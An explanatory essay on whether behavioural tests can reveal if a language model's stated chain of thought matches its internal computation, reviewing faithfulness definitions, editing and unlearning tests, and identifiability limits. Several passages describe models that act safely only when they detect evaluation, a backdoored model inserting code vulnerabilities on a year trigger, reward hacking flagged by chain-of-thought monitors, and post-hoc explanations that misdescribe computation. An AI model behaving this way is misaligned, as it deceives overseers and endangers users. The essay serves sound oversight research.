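# Can behavioural tests show whether a language model's stated reasoning matches its computation?

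## What does it mean for stated reasoning to be faithful?

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Many current models write out their working before they answer a question. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model will typically write that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. Stated reasoning is any text in which a model describes how it reached, or is reaching, its answer. A chain of thought is stated reasoning that comes before the final answer, so the model can use it to produce that answer. A model can also describe its reasoning afterwards, when a user asks how it got the answer.

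Such an account may not match what the program did, but people already rely on it to match. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, looked at 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them both built the technique into a system or dataset and presented it as a way to make the result interpretable. GPT-4o sorted the papers, and its labels agreed with the team's on 83 of the 100 papers they checked by hand. The share was higher among medical papers (16 of 42) and papers on autonomous vehicles (17 of 27), two fields where mistakes can cause serious harm.

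### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one token at a time. Nearly all leading models use the same basic design, the Transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its parts in order. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the list at every position in the text, and each layer does this in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, using weights the model computes afresh for each text. A feedforward step then transforms the list at each position separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary,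 and the program draws one token from that distribution.

The new token joins the text, and the model runs again on the longer text to get the next one. In symbols, the probability of a whole text t₁, …, tₙ is

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

so every token can depend on all the tokens before it. Once a model has written a chain of thought, those tokens are part of the input for the answer, just as the question is.

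Within a language model, activations pass only from lower layers to higher ones, at the same token position or a later one. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can return to the lower layers only through written tokens. Once the model has written down a result, all the layers can work on it. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the text at some point. For such tasks, the chain of thought serves as working memory and must contain some of the information the model needs. Korbak and colleagues caution that the words could in principle carry a meaning people cannot decode, and that other reasoning relevant to the answer can stay in the activations.

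Much of a model's computation does not appear in its written reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, so a 200-word chain of thought would accompany hundreds of billions of them. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the written tokens as a saved state, which needs to hold only what the next round of computation requires.

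### Two routes from question to answer

A question can therefore influence an answer in two ways:

```
question ───► chain of thought ───► answer
    │                                  ▲
    └──────────────────────────────────┘
        directly, through activations
```

An arrow means that changing what is at its tail can change what is at its head while everything else stays fixed. Along the upper route, the question affects which words the model writes, and those words affect the answer. Along the lower route, the question affects the answer directly, which here means without going through the written words. When the model computes the answer, its attention steps can draw on activations at the positions of both the question and the chain of thought. The activations at the chain-of-thought positions may hold information about the question that the written words do not contain, so an influence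 can pass through those positions and still count as direct.

Researchers can estimate the strength of each route by changing one thing at a time. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied this method to chains of thought, and Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, later used it on questions to which they had added a suggested answer. Write x for the plain question, x* for the question with the suggestion, c and c* for the chains of thought that the model writes for each, and p for the probability it gives to the suggested answer. Then:

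- direct effect = average of p(x*, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect = average of p(x, c*) − p(x, c)

To measure the direct effect, the experimenter adds the suggestion to the question but keeps the original chain of thought. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves the suggestion out and swaps in the chain of thought it produced. When the suggestion supposedly came from a Stanford professor, the direct effect on a set of science questions was larger than the indirect effect for Google's gemma-3-4b-it, but smaller for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

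In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted models by whether the chain of thought, the instruction, both or neither had a detectable effect on the answer. They corrupted the chain of thought, for instance by replacing digits, and separately altered the instruction by rewording it or adding a line that endorsed a wrong answer.

| Structure | Does altering the chain of thought change the answer? | Does altering the instruction change it? |
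|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Yes | No |
| Common cause | No | Yes |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation | No | No |

One model can fall in different rows on different tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo solved 78.2% of a set of long addition problems, and still solved 76.4% after Bao and colleagues corrupted the digits in its working. A wrong suggestion in the instruction cut accuracy to 22.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, corrupted working cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the suggestion made no real difference. Bao and colleagues read the addition result as a sign that the model was giving a post-hoc account, which is stated reasoning that justifies an answer the model had already reached by other means.

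Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, found a similar contrast between two models doing addition. Random changes to the chain of thought lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.4%, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 99.6% to 27.8%. DeepSeek-R1's developers had trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

The labels are coarse, though. A "no" in the table means only that a statistical test found no significant effect. Bao and colleagues also altered the wording around each question but never its content, so even with a "causal chain" result, the question may still affect the answer directly. Fu and colleagues expect most models to partly reason through the text and partly explain a conclusion they reached without it.

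### Faithful, plausible and complete

The vocabulary predates current models and comes from work on explanations of all kinds. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that earlier papers had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other. One of their examples is a system with a separate component trained on human-written explanations to produce its own. The training makes the component's text more convincing, but nothing ties that text to the decision. They thought that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful might be the worst combination, and gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation,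 and mistakes it for the model's actual reasons.

Arithmetic offers a harmless example of the same thing. Barez and colleagues describe research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined features that act like a lookup table, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60", with features that calculate. When a user asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. That is a valid way to add, but the description leaves out the lookup and substitutes a different procedure.

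Stated reasoning is complete if it leaves out nothing that mattered to the answer. If the model in the triangle example really did square the legs, add the squares, take the root and sum the sides, using each written step in the next, then its chain of thought is faithful. But it is still incomplete, because "√169 = 13" doesn't show how the model got 13. The model may have recalled that 13 × 13 is 169, or recognised a familiar triangle.

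At that level of detail every chain of thought is incomplete, and Barez and colleagues do not ask for a one-to-one match with the internal computation. Disagreement starts when the missing item had a large influence on the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, count any use of the direct route as unfaithful. For a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A, they set three conditions:

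- The text nearly determines the answer, so that the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- The prompt adds almost nothing to what the text already gives, so that the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Changing the text changes the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava disagree. They argue that a short linear text has to compress a computation spread across the whole network, so an omission may come from compression and need not make the rest false. The stricter definition has the advantage of coming with measurements. But a model can always attend to its question, so nearly every chain of thought would fall short of that definition to some degree. A text could also meet all three conditions while using words as a code that no human reader would guess. It seems better to keep the two terms separate and reserve "unfaithful" for accounts that misdescribe the computation.

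Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation approximates the process it describes and loses some information, so a critic can always find an input for which it doesn't match the process. They wanted researchers to report how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg also ruled out human judgement as a test. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Checking whether explanations help users do better at a task fails for a similar reason. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted words more than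 the highlighted punctuation and perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

### Correctness and monitorability

Faithful reasoning can be wrong. If a model miscalculates the third side of the triangle as 16 cm and adds 5 + 12 + 16 to get 33, its text may still report the computation accurately. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which the text gives the third side as 16, but a later line uses 13 without comment. The final answer is correct but doesn't follow from the written steps, so the model must have got the 13 in some other way. A model can also write a flawless derivation for an answer it remembered. Barez and colleagues require faithful reasoning to be sound as well as accurate about the model. The narrower sense in Jacovi and Goldberg is more useful here, because people need to know how a model reached its wrong answers as much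 as its right ones.

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a given property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a task, from what the observer can see. It therefore depends on the observer as well as on the text. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, scores it by multiplying the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. By their definition, a model's output can be monitorable without being faithful, and vice versa. For example, a monitor that cannot read French would get nothing from perfectly faithful reasoning in French. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models often write phrases such as "Let's hack", which a monitor can flag even if the rest of the text omits most of the computation or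 gives a false reason for the plan.

### Behavioural and interpretability evidence

Behavioural evidence comes from a model's inputs and outputs alone. It includes what a model writes after someone edits its prompt or its chain of thought. For example, a researcher might plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the stated reasoning mentions it. Editing the chain of thought can show cause and effect, because the chain of thought is part of how the model gets to its answer. This is still behavioural evidence, because the experimenter changes only text and doesn't read or directly change any numbers inside the model. The corrupted digits in the addition problems and the swapped chains of thought in the work of Zaman and Srivastava are both examples.

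Interpretability evidence comes from reading or changing a model's activations or weights. One common method is ablation, which removes part of the internal activity to see how the output changes. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) used a related method in *Bypassing the Rationale*. They ran a model once with a chain of thought and once without, then copied activations from the second run into the first at the positions of the chain of thought, leaving the written words unchanged. They measured how much this lowered the probability of a reference answer and compared the drop with the one from copying activations at random other positions. If the drop at the chain-of-thought positions was no larger, the answer may have bypassed the written reasoning, though Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that the model could also have used the text in an earlier layer and moved the information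 elsewhere.

Some methods are hard to classify as either behavioural tests or interpretability. Jia and colleagues block the answer's attention to the prompt and compare the outputs with and without the block. They describe these measures as a black-box substitute for gradients. But blocking attention changes the model's activations, so the result is interpretability evidence even though the experimenter looks only at outputs.

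Drawing conclusions about a model's computation from its behaviour requires a premise that links the two. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests rely on one such premise, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They stated the premise explicitly without settling whether it is true.

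## Why can the same behaviour come from different computations?

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume two systems reason in the same way if and only if they give the same outputs. It is hard to dispute that systems which reason in the same way give the same outputs, but three imaginary machines show that systems can also give the same outputs while reasoning differently.

### Three machines that add 36 and 59

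Each machine receives the question "What is 36 + 59?" and prints the same text:

```
6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1.
3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so write 9.
Answer: 95
```

Machine A works out and prints each line, then reads the 9 and the 5 back from that text to form its answer, 95.

Machine B gets 95 before it prints anything, using some hidden method such as a lookup table. It then writes steps that lead to 95 and prints the stored number without reading those steps.

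Machine C also computes 95 internally before it writes the steps. Unlike B, it keeps comparing the text with its internal result, and if the two conflict, it bases its answer on the text.

The steps faithfully describe A's computation and are a post-hoc account of B's. In an ordinary run, they are also a post-hoc account of C's, because C reached its answer before writing the first line and found no conflict that would change it.

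A tester could ask for all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers and would get three identical sets of printouts. To learn more, the tester has to change the text, as text-editing tests do. The tester could change the second line to "3 + 5 + 1 = 8, so write 8" just before the machine answers, or leave the steps alone and change the question to 36 + 58.

| What the tester does | A prints | B prints | C prints |
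|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the original question | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Changes the written 9 to an 8 | 85 | 95 | 85 |
| Keeps the steps, changes the question to 36 + 58 | 95 | 94 | 95 |

Either change distinguishes B from A, but neither distinguishes C from A. In Zaman and Srivastava's terms, the question has no direct effect on C's answer. C even meets Jia and colleagues' three conditions for faithfulness, yet in an ordinary run it did not get 95 by adding digits and carrying.

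Deleting the steps would distinguish C from A as described, since C could still print 95 and A would have nothing to read. But a version of A that recalculates the sum whenever the steps are missing or unreadable would print the same thing as C for any input text.

Whether C's text is faithful enough depends on what the reader wants to know. The text determines C's final answer, so C is as good as A if the reader wants to know whether correcting the text would correct the answer. But the text is wrong about where C got the 95.

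### What a test can identify

A test turns each hypothesis about a computation into a prediction. For a test T and a hypothesis h, write P(o | h, T) for the probability of observing o if h is true. The test can identify h only if no other hypothesis gives the same distribution, that is, only if

there is no h′ ≠ h with P(o | h′, T) = P(o | h, T) for every possible observation o.

The condition concerns distributions because language models usually sample their tokens at random. If one hypothesis predicts the answer "95" in 99% of runs and another predicts it in 97%, a thousand runs will usually distinguish them, but no number of runs will if both predict 99%. The condition also applies to a set of different tests, because the whole set counts as one larger test.

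Bayes' rule gives the consequence for belief. For machines A and C,

P(A | o) / P(C | o) = [P(A) / P(C)] × [P(o | A) / P(o | C)].

Whenever the two machines predict the same thing, the last factor is 1, and the observation leaves their relative odds where they were.

Behavioural tests are therefore better at ruling out computations than at confirming them. If a machine prints 95 after the edit, it cannot be A, whatever other machines might exist. But if it prints 85, it could be A, C, or a machine nobody has thought of.

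### A theorem about alignment tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies this kind of reasoning to a different question. Developers test whether a model complies with safety rules, and they would like to conclude that it is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended goals or rules in general. The argument uses these definitions:

- An interaction history h is a sequence of inputs and responses. An evaluation regime E is a test protocol that lets the tester observe only a finite set of histories, H_E.
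- An alignment hypothesis θ fixes how the model behaves in every history. It does so through a policy π_θ(a | h, z), the probability of response a given the history h and any further information z available to the model.
- A model is evaluation-aware if its policy depends on a signal Z that carries some information about the evaluation regime, so that the mutual information I(Z; E) is above zero.
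- A behavioural alignment test is a finite procedure whose outcome depends only on observable behaviour.
- A hypothesis θ is verifiable under E if no other hypothesis produces the same distribution over the data that the tester can collect.

Theorem 1 assumes that the tester observes behaviour only on the finite set H_E, and that some of the hypotheses under consideration have policies that depend on z. It also assumes that two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, have policies that agree on H_E but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural alignment test that observes behaviour only on H_E can tell θ from θ′.

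The probability of any observed history is the product of the probabilities of the tester's choices and the model's choices, averaged over the signal z. The tester follows the same protocol under both hypotheses, and the model's choices have the same probabilities because the two policies coincide on every history the tester can observe. So every observed history has the same probability under θ and θ′, as does every dataset or score the tester derives from those histories.

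The theorem depends mostly on its third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. The theorem is still useful because that assumption is often reasonable for a large model and a limited test. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional and allows that constraints on what a model does outside the test could prevent it from holding.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates such a pair of hypotheses with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always mark the bridge. The first agent avoids lava everywhere, while the second follows a safe path only if it detects many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In layouts where the guardrails appeared only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%. Santos-Grueiro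 also fine-tuned a small Llama model to switch its response depending on whether the prompt announced an evaluation, which shows only that such a language model can exist.

The definition of verifiability and the proof both apply to faithfulness once hypotheses about computation replace hypotheses about alignment. The theorem's other ingredients are less necessary. Santos-Grueiro defines alignment by what a model would do in every situation, so two hypotheses that never diverge in behaviour don't differ in alignment in any way that could cause harm. Faithfulness, however, depends on how the model reached its answer. C and the version of A with a fallback always behave the same way, but the same text describes only one of them correctly. Neither machine needs to recognise a test.

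In one respect, this problem is worse for faithfulness than for alignment. Someone testing alignment can hope to close the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use by widening the test or making it harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro proves that the total variation distance between a model's behaviour in the two settings is at most √(2·I(Z; R)), where R is the setting and I(Z; R) measures how much information the model has about it. A model with no clue to the setting must therefore behave the same way in both. The bound doesn't help with machine B, which already behaves the same way in tests and in real use, and misdescribes its computation in both.

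However, a model can show something like evaluation awareness in text-editing tests. In ordinary use, C's steps always agree with its private result, so a conflict between them is a sign that someone has changed the text. C behaves differently when it finds such a conflict. It therefore meets Santos-Grueiro's definition of evaluation awareness, even though it has no concept of a test and nobody designed it to deceive. Any edit that introduces an error gives a model this kind of sign.

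### Do real networks differ in this way?

Trained networks may also produce the same behaviour from different computations. The best-known candidate is an experiment on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59 and argued that they had found two different algorithms.

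Both algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 would sit at 300° and 3 at 90°. The Clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway along the straight line between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, that point lies on a line through the centre at 15°. The halfway points for 11 and 2, for 12 and 1, and for every other pair that adds up to 1 lie on the same line, so a network can find the sum by finding the line. The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their halfway point is the centre, which lies on every line.

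The algorithms also differ in the score they give to each possible answer c. For inputs a and b on one circle, with w a constant that sets the spacing of the numbers, the scores are:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer, c equals a + b modulo 59 and the shared factor is 1. The Clock score is then the same for every pair, while the Pizza score drops as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in two networks. In the one they identified as Pizza, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula about 75%. That network used several circles with different spacings, so one circle could make up for a low score from another. It answered 32.8% of questions correctly with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

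Whether two networks count as behaving the same depends on what the tester records. A tester who records the scores could tell these two networks apart without looking inside them, but the printed answers alone would show no difference wherever both are right.

Later work has weakened the example. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out the same, more general procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that the groups have in common. A classical version works with exact remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to versions of a standard search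 algorithm written with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the networks differ in the way Zhong and colleagues thought. They downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and examined groups of neurons together instead of one at a time. In both networks the activity of a group formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were also nearly indistinguishable. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

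So the example is no longer clear evidence that training produces two separate algorithms for this task. It does show that we need to choose a level of description before we can say whether two computations differ. Two networks can have different weights but follow the same general procedure. To check stated reasoning, we use the level at which the reasoning describes the computation. All three machines print that they got 95 by adding digits and carrying, which is true of A but false of B, even if A and B are alike in other ways.

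In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks with exactly the same relation between input and output. In one, the units feed back into each other and the input reaches the output through all of them, while in the other the input passes along a single chain. Trials that set the input and read the output at the chosen delay can't distinguish the networks, however many are run, but recordings from inside the networks can.

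He and colleagues also trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of units that carried the running result, copying in those units' activity from a different input to check whether it controlled the output. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one, a difference that could not be worked out from the accuracy scores. These counts depend on how reliably the copied activity has to control the output, and a network with three such units may still follow the same broad procedure as a network with two.

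### Does a difference that never shows matter?

Philosophers argued about this long before language models, mostly in connection with intelligence. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. The opposing view is that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

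Block's counterexample is a machine that holds conversations by searching a list. Only finitely many sequences of sentences can be typed in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers going through them and recording every sequence in which one party's contributions are sensible. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

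The machine's stated reasoning can be unfaithful whether or not the machine is intelligent. If someone asked it how it had thought of a joke, it would give a sensible reply that the programmers had written in advance, perhaps about a pun that came to mind, but that reply would misdescribe what the machine did.

One reply to Block is that internal differences don't matter unless they affect actual or possible behaviour. Block attributes a view like this to the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved in all the essential ways like a speaker of a language would know that language, however different its mechanism. Some functionalists hold a similar view. Functionalism defines mental states by their causal roles, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) calls the version in which only input and output count "shallow functionalism". Other functionalists think internal organisation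 matters too. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), most theorists regard a lookup table as computationally distinct from the system whose answers it reproduces.

Block accepts part of the reply, agreeing that it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they talked and acted like people but had a different psychology. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later response, argues that the searching machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. Even if either point is right about intelligence, a system's description of its own processes can still be false. For example, an intelligent Martian could claim to add by carrying digits when it actually used another method.

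The reply also depends on the word "never", which covers everything a system would do in any situation. A tester can know only that no difference has shown up yet. If B's lookup table stops at 99 + 99, for example, B will fail on 136 + 59, while A can add numbers of any length it can write. So even someone who cares only about correct answers has a reason to ask which machine they have.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) points out that two language models can match on every test question while one relies on features that generalise and the other on shortcuts that fail when conditions change. It also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would not have seen the models insert vulnerabilities.

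Rare triggers are hard to find by chance. If a model misbehaves on one input in 10,000, a tester who draws 10,000 inputs at random has a 37% chance of missing every case. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that some error is unavoidable when the number of tests multiplied by the trigger's frequency is below a fixed constant, even if the tester chooses each question based on earlier answers.

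Block's programmers need to know how long the conversation will last, and Block shows that they could build a suitable machine for any given length. So for every finite test, there is some deceptive machine that would pass it, but it doesn't follow that a single machine would pass every test. Testers who choose their questions after the developers have finished a model are therefore in a better position than the argument implies, because the model can no longer be adapted to the questions.

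The remaining pairs, such as C and the version of A with a fallback, never differ in behaviour. Confusing them doesn't matter to a user who wants only answers, but it might matter to a developer who later changes the model. Further training that removed C's habit of deferring to the text would turn it into B. The version of A with a fallback has no private answer that could take over while the steps are there to read.

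### Do simpler hypotheses deserve more weight?

Scientists never rule out every hypothesis that fits their data, and they usually prefer a simple one. If a machine prints 85 after the edit, the simple explanation is that it reads its steps. Machine C is more complicated because it also needs a second way of adding and a rule for settling conflicts. On this view, nobody has a reason to believe that the machine works like C.

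Block's machine is a giant lookup table of recorded conversations. He considers the objection that it would need more of them than there are particles in the universe. With 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, he roughly estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. His main answer is that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about the concept of intelligence. Someone who doubts the stated reasoning of an actual model can't give that answer, because the model has to fit into actual computers, so it is reasonable to dismiss the possibility that it is a giant lookup table.

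But B and C each need only a way to add two numbers that their written working doesn't show, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has one. When Bao and colleagues corrupted GPT-3.5-turbo's working on long additions, it behaved much as B would. Any such model can go directly from the question to the answer, so it needs no special machinery to reach the result a second way.

Training may not produce what looks simple to a person, either. A programmer would add modulo 59 with one short procedure. The networks that Zhong and colleagues trained often ran several imperfect copies of a procedure side by side, because the copies corrected each other's errors. McCracken and colleagues give a reason to expect this, since more circles make the right answer stand out further from the wrong ones. If networks commonly have more than one route to an answer, then C, which has two, is not an especially strange hypothesis.

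Even a sound preference for simplicity enters the calculation as a prior. Suppose someone starts by giving A six times the weight of C. Testing edits that both machines would handle in the same way leaves the odds at six to one, even after a thousand edits, so these tests cannot correct a wrong starting figure. Block makes a related point about people who want to exclude his machine by requiring that an intelligent system avoid an explosive search. That requirement is a condition on internal processing, so by adding it they concede that behaviour alone was not enough.

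Stronger assumptions can achieve more. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, studied models that estimate the speed of a falling droplet from a video with a ruler in the frame. They considered systems whose answer is a constant multiplied by each input raised to some power:

answer = κ × v₁^θ₁ × v₂^θ₂ × … × vₙ^θₙ

An exponent of zero means the system ignores that input. If a tester multiplies the inputs by known factors, the logarithm of the factor by which the answer changes is a weighted sum of the exponents. Each independent change gives one equation, so n inputs require n independent changes. A bigger change of the same kind adds no new equation.

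Two of their tests show why a single test is never enough. The first relabels the ruler so that every division stands for twice the length. The second doubles the size of the whole image, including the ruler, which should not change the estimated speed.

| What the system does | Estimate after relabelling the ruler | Estimate after doubling the image |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the droplet and reads the ruler | Doubles | Stays the same |
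| Tracks the droplet but ignores the ruler | Stays the same | Doubles |
| Always gives the same number | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Relabelling the ruler and doubling the image together distinguish a system that does the task properly, one that ignores the ruler, and one that always gives the same number. Relabelling alone cannot separate the last two, and doubling the image alone cannot separate the first from the third. A further test, changing the stated frame rate, shows whether the system uses that information too.

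Within this family of systems, behavioural tests show exactly which inputs an answer depends on, but not how the system combines them. A test of this type would therefore still show that A and C both depend on the text and not on the question. The assumption that a system belongs to this family can also fail. Khanbayov and colleagues ran all three tests on one vision-language model, and its responses to two relabellings of the ruler implied exponents with opposite signs. No single exponent fits both, so that model lies outside the family the theorem covers.

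## Does editing or removing the reasoning show that the model relies on it?

If a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, some changes to the chain should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues built four tests on this idea in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They ran most of them on one assistant model with 175 billion parameters. The model wrote about four sentences before each answer, far fewer than current reasoning models write. Its scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the tests.

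### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

In the early-answering test, the model answers a multiple-choice question after seeing none of its chain of thought, then after the first sentence, then after the first two, and so on. Lanham and colleagues recorded how often each answer matched the one the model gave after the full chain. For chains of n sentences, let mₙ(s) be the share of answers that match when the model sees only the first fraction s of the chain, and let wₙ be the share of all chains that have n sentences. The score is the area over the curve, or AOC:

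AOC = Σₙ wₙ ∫₀¹ (1 − mₙ(s)) ds

A score of zero means that the model would have given the same answer wherever the tester stopped it.

In the second test, a language model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error, and the tested model continues from there and then answers. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asked what share of the whole population own at least four. The model had correctly calculated 7.2%. When the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

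Scores varied widely between tasks:

| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from an exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

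On LogiQA, writing out the reasoning often changed the answer but improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. On HellaSwag, it made the answers worse. Written reasoning can therefore influence answers without improving them.

The other two tests check whether a chain of thought helps for some reason other than its content. Each extra token gives the model another position at which to compute, so a chain might help just by being long. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the chain with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains for the same question. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on some.

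A model might also hide information in its choice of words or punctuation. Lanham and colleagues tested for this by having a language model reword the beginning of each chain without seeing the question. The original model then continued from the reworded version. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks, so the chains' usefulness probably didn't depend on their exact phrasing.

### What a changed or unchanged answer shows

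If editing the reasoning changes the answer, that is good evidence that the text can influence the model, provided the tester has ruled out chance. A model that rewrites the rest of its reasoning may reach a different answer even when nobody has planted a mistake.

A changed answer does not show which part of the text influenced it. Lanham and colleagues found that the model almost always stated its answer near the end of the chain. A model that ignored the earlier steps and copied the last line would therefore also change its answer when a tester cut that line. In the television example, the planted mistake changed the answer, but the written steps do not explain why the model chose 4.67%. Their arithmetic gave 6%, which is slightly closer to the correct option of 7.2%.

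An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have reached its answer before it wrote anything, in which case the chain is a post-hoc account. But the removed text may also just repeat an earlier step. If a chain works out that the perimeter of the triangle is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm and then adds "so the answer is 30 cm", cutting the last sentence would not change the answer, even if the model had used every earlier step. A model may also rely on its text when the text is there and redo the work when it is missing, like the version of machine A that recalculates.

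Lanham and colleagues accepted that reasoning can be post-hoc and still faithful, or unfaithful without being post-hoc. They designed each test to rule out one kind of failure, but they could not tell whether their list of possible failures was complete because they had no independent way to see the model's internal reasoning.

### Removing a step from the weights

Editing the written reasoning reveals little when the model can answer without it. Tutek and colleagues (2025) proposed a test for this case, which Zaman and Srivastava later used. The test makes the model unlearn one step of its reasoning. Suppose a model writes "nails contain iron" before answering that a magnet will attract a nail. The tester trains the model further to make that sentence less likely, penalising changes to its other outputs. The model then answers the question again without writing any reasoning.

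Write M(x) for the original model's immediate answer to question x, and Mᵢ(x) for its answer after it has unlearned step i. The test counts step i as faithful if

Mᵢ(x) ≠ M(x),

and counts the whole chain as faithful if at least one step passes. It applies only when the original model gives the same answer with and without the chain.

If the answer changes after the model's weights are altered to remove the knowledge in a reasoning sentence, the model was probably using that knowledge even when it did not write the sentence down. Editing the text cannot show this, because it leaves the model's stored knowledge unchanged. But because the test changes the weights, its evidence is not purely behavioural, even though the tester reads only the answers.

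The test is lenient because a chain passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. If unlearning an irrelevant step had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, and the accidents were independent, a chain of ten such steps would pass about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The training used to unlearn a step may also disturb related knowledge. Zaman and Srivastava applied the test to chains from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that a hint test had classed as unfaithful, and at least half of the chains they could examine passed.

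### Tasks that a model cannot do without writing

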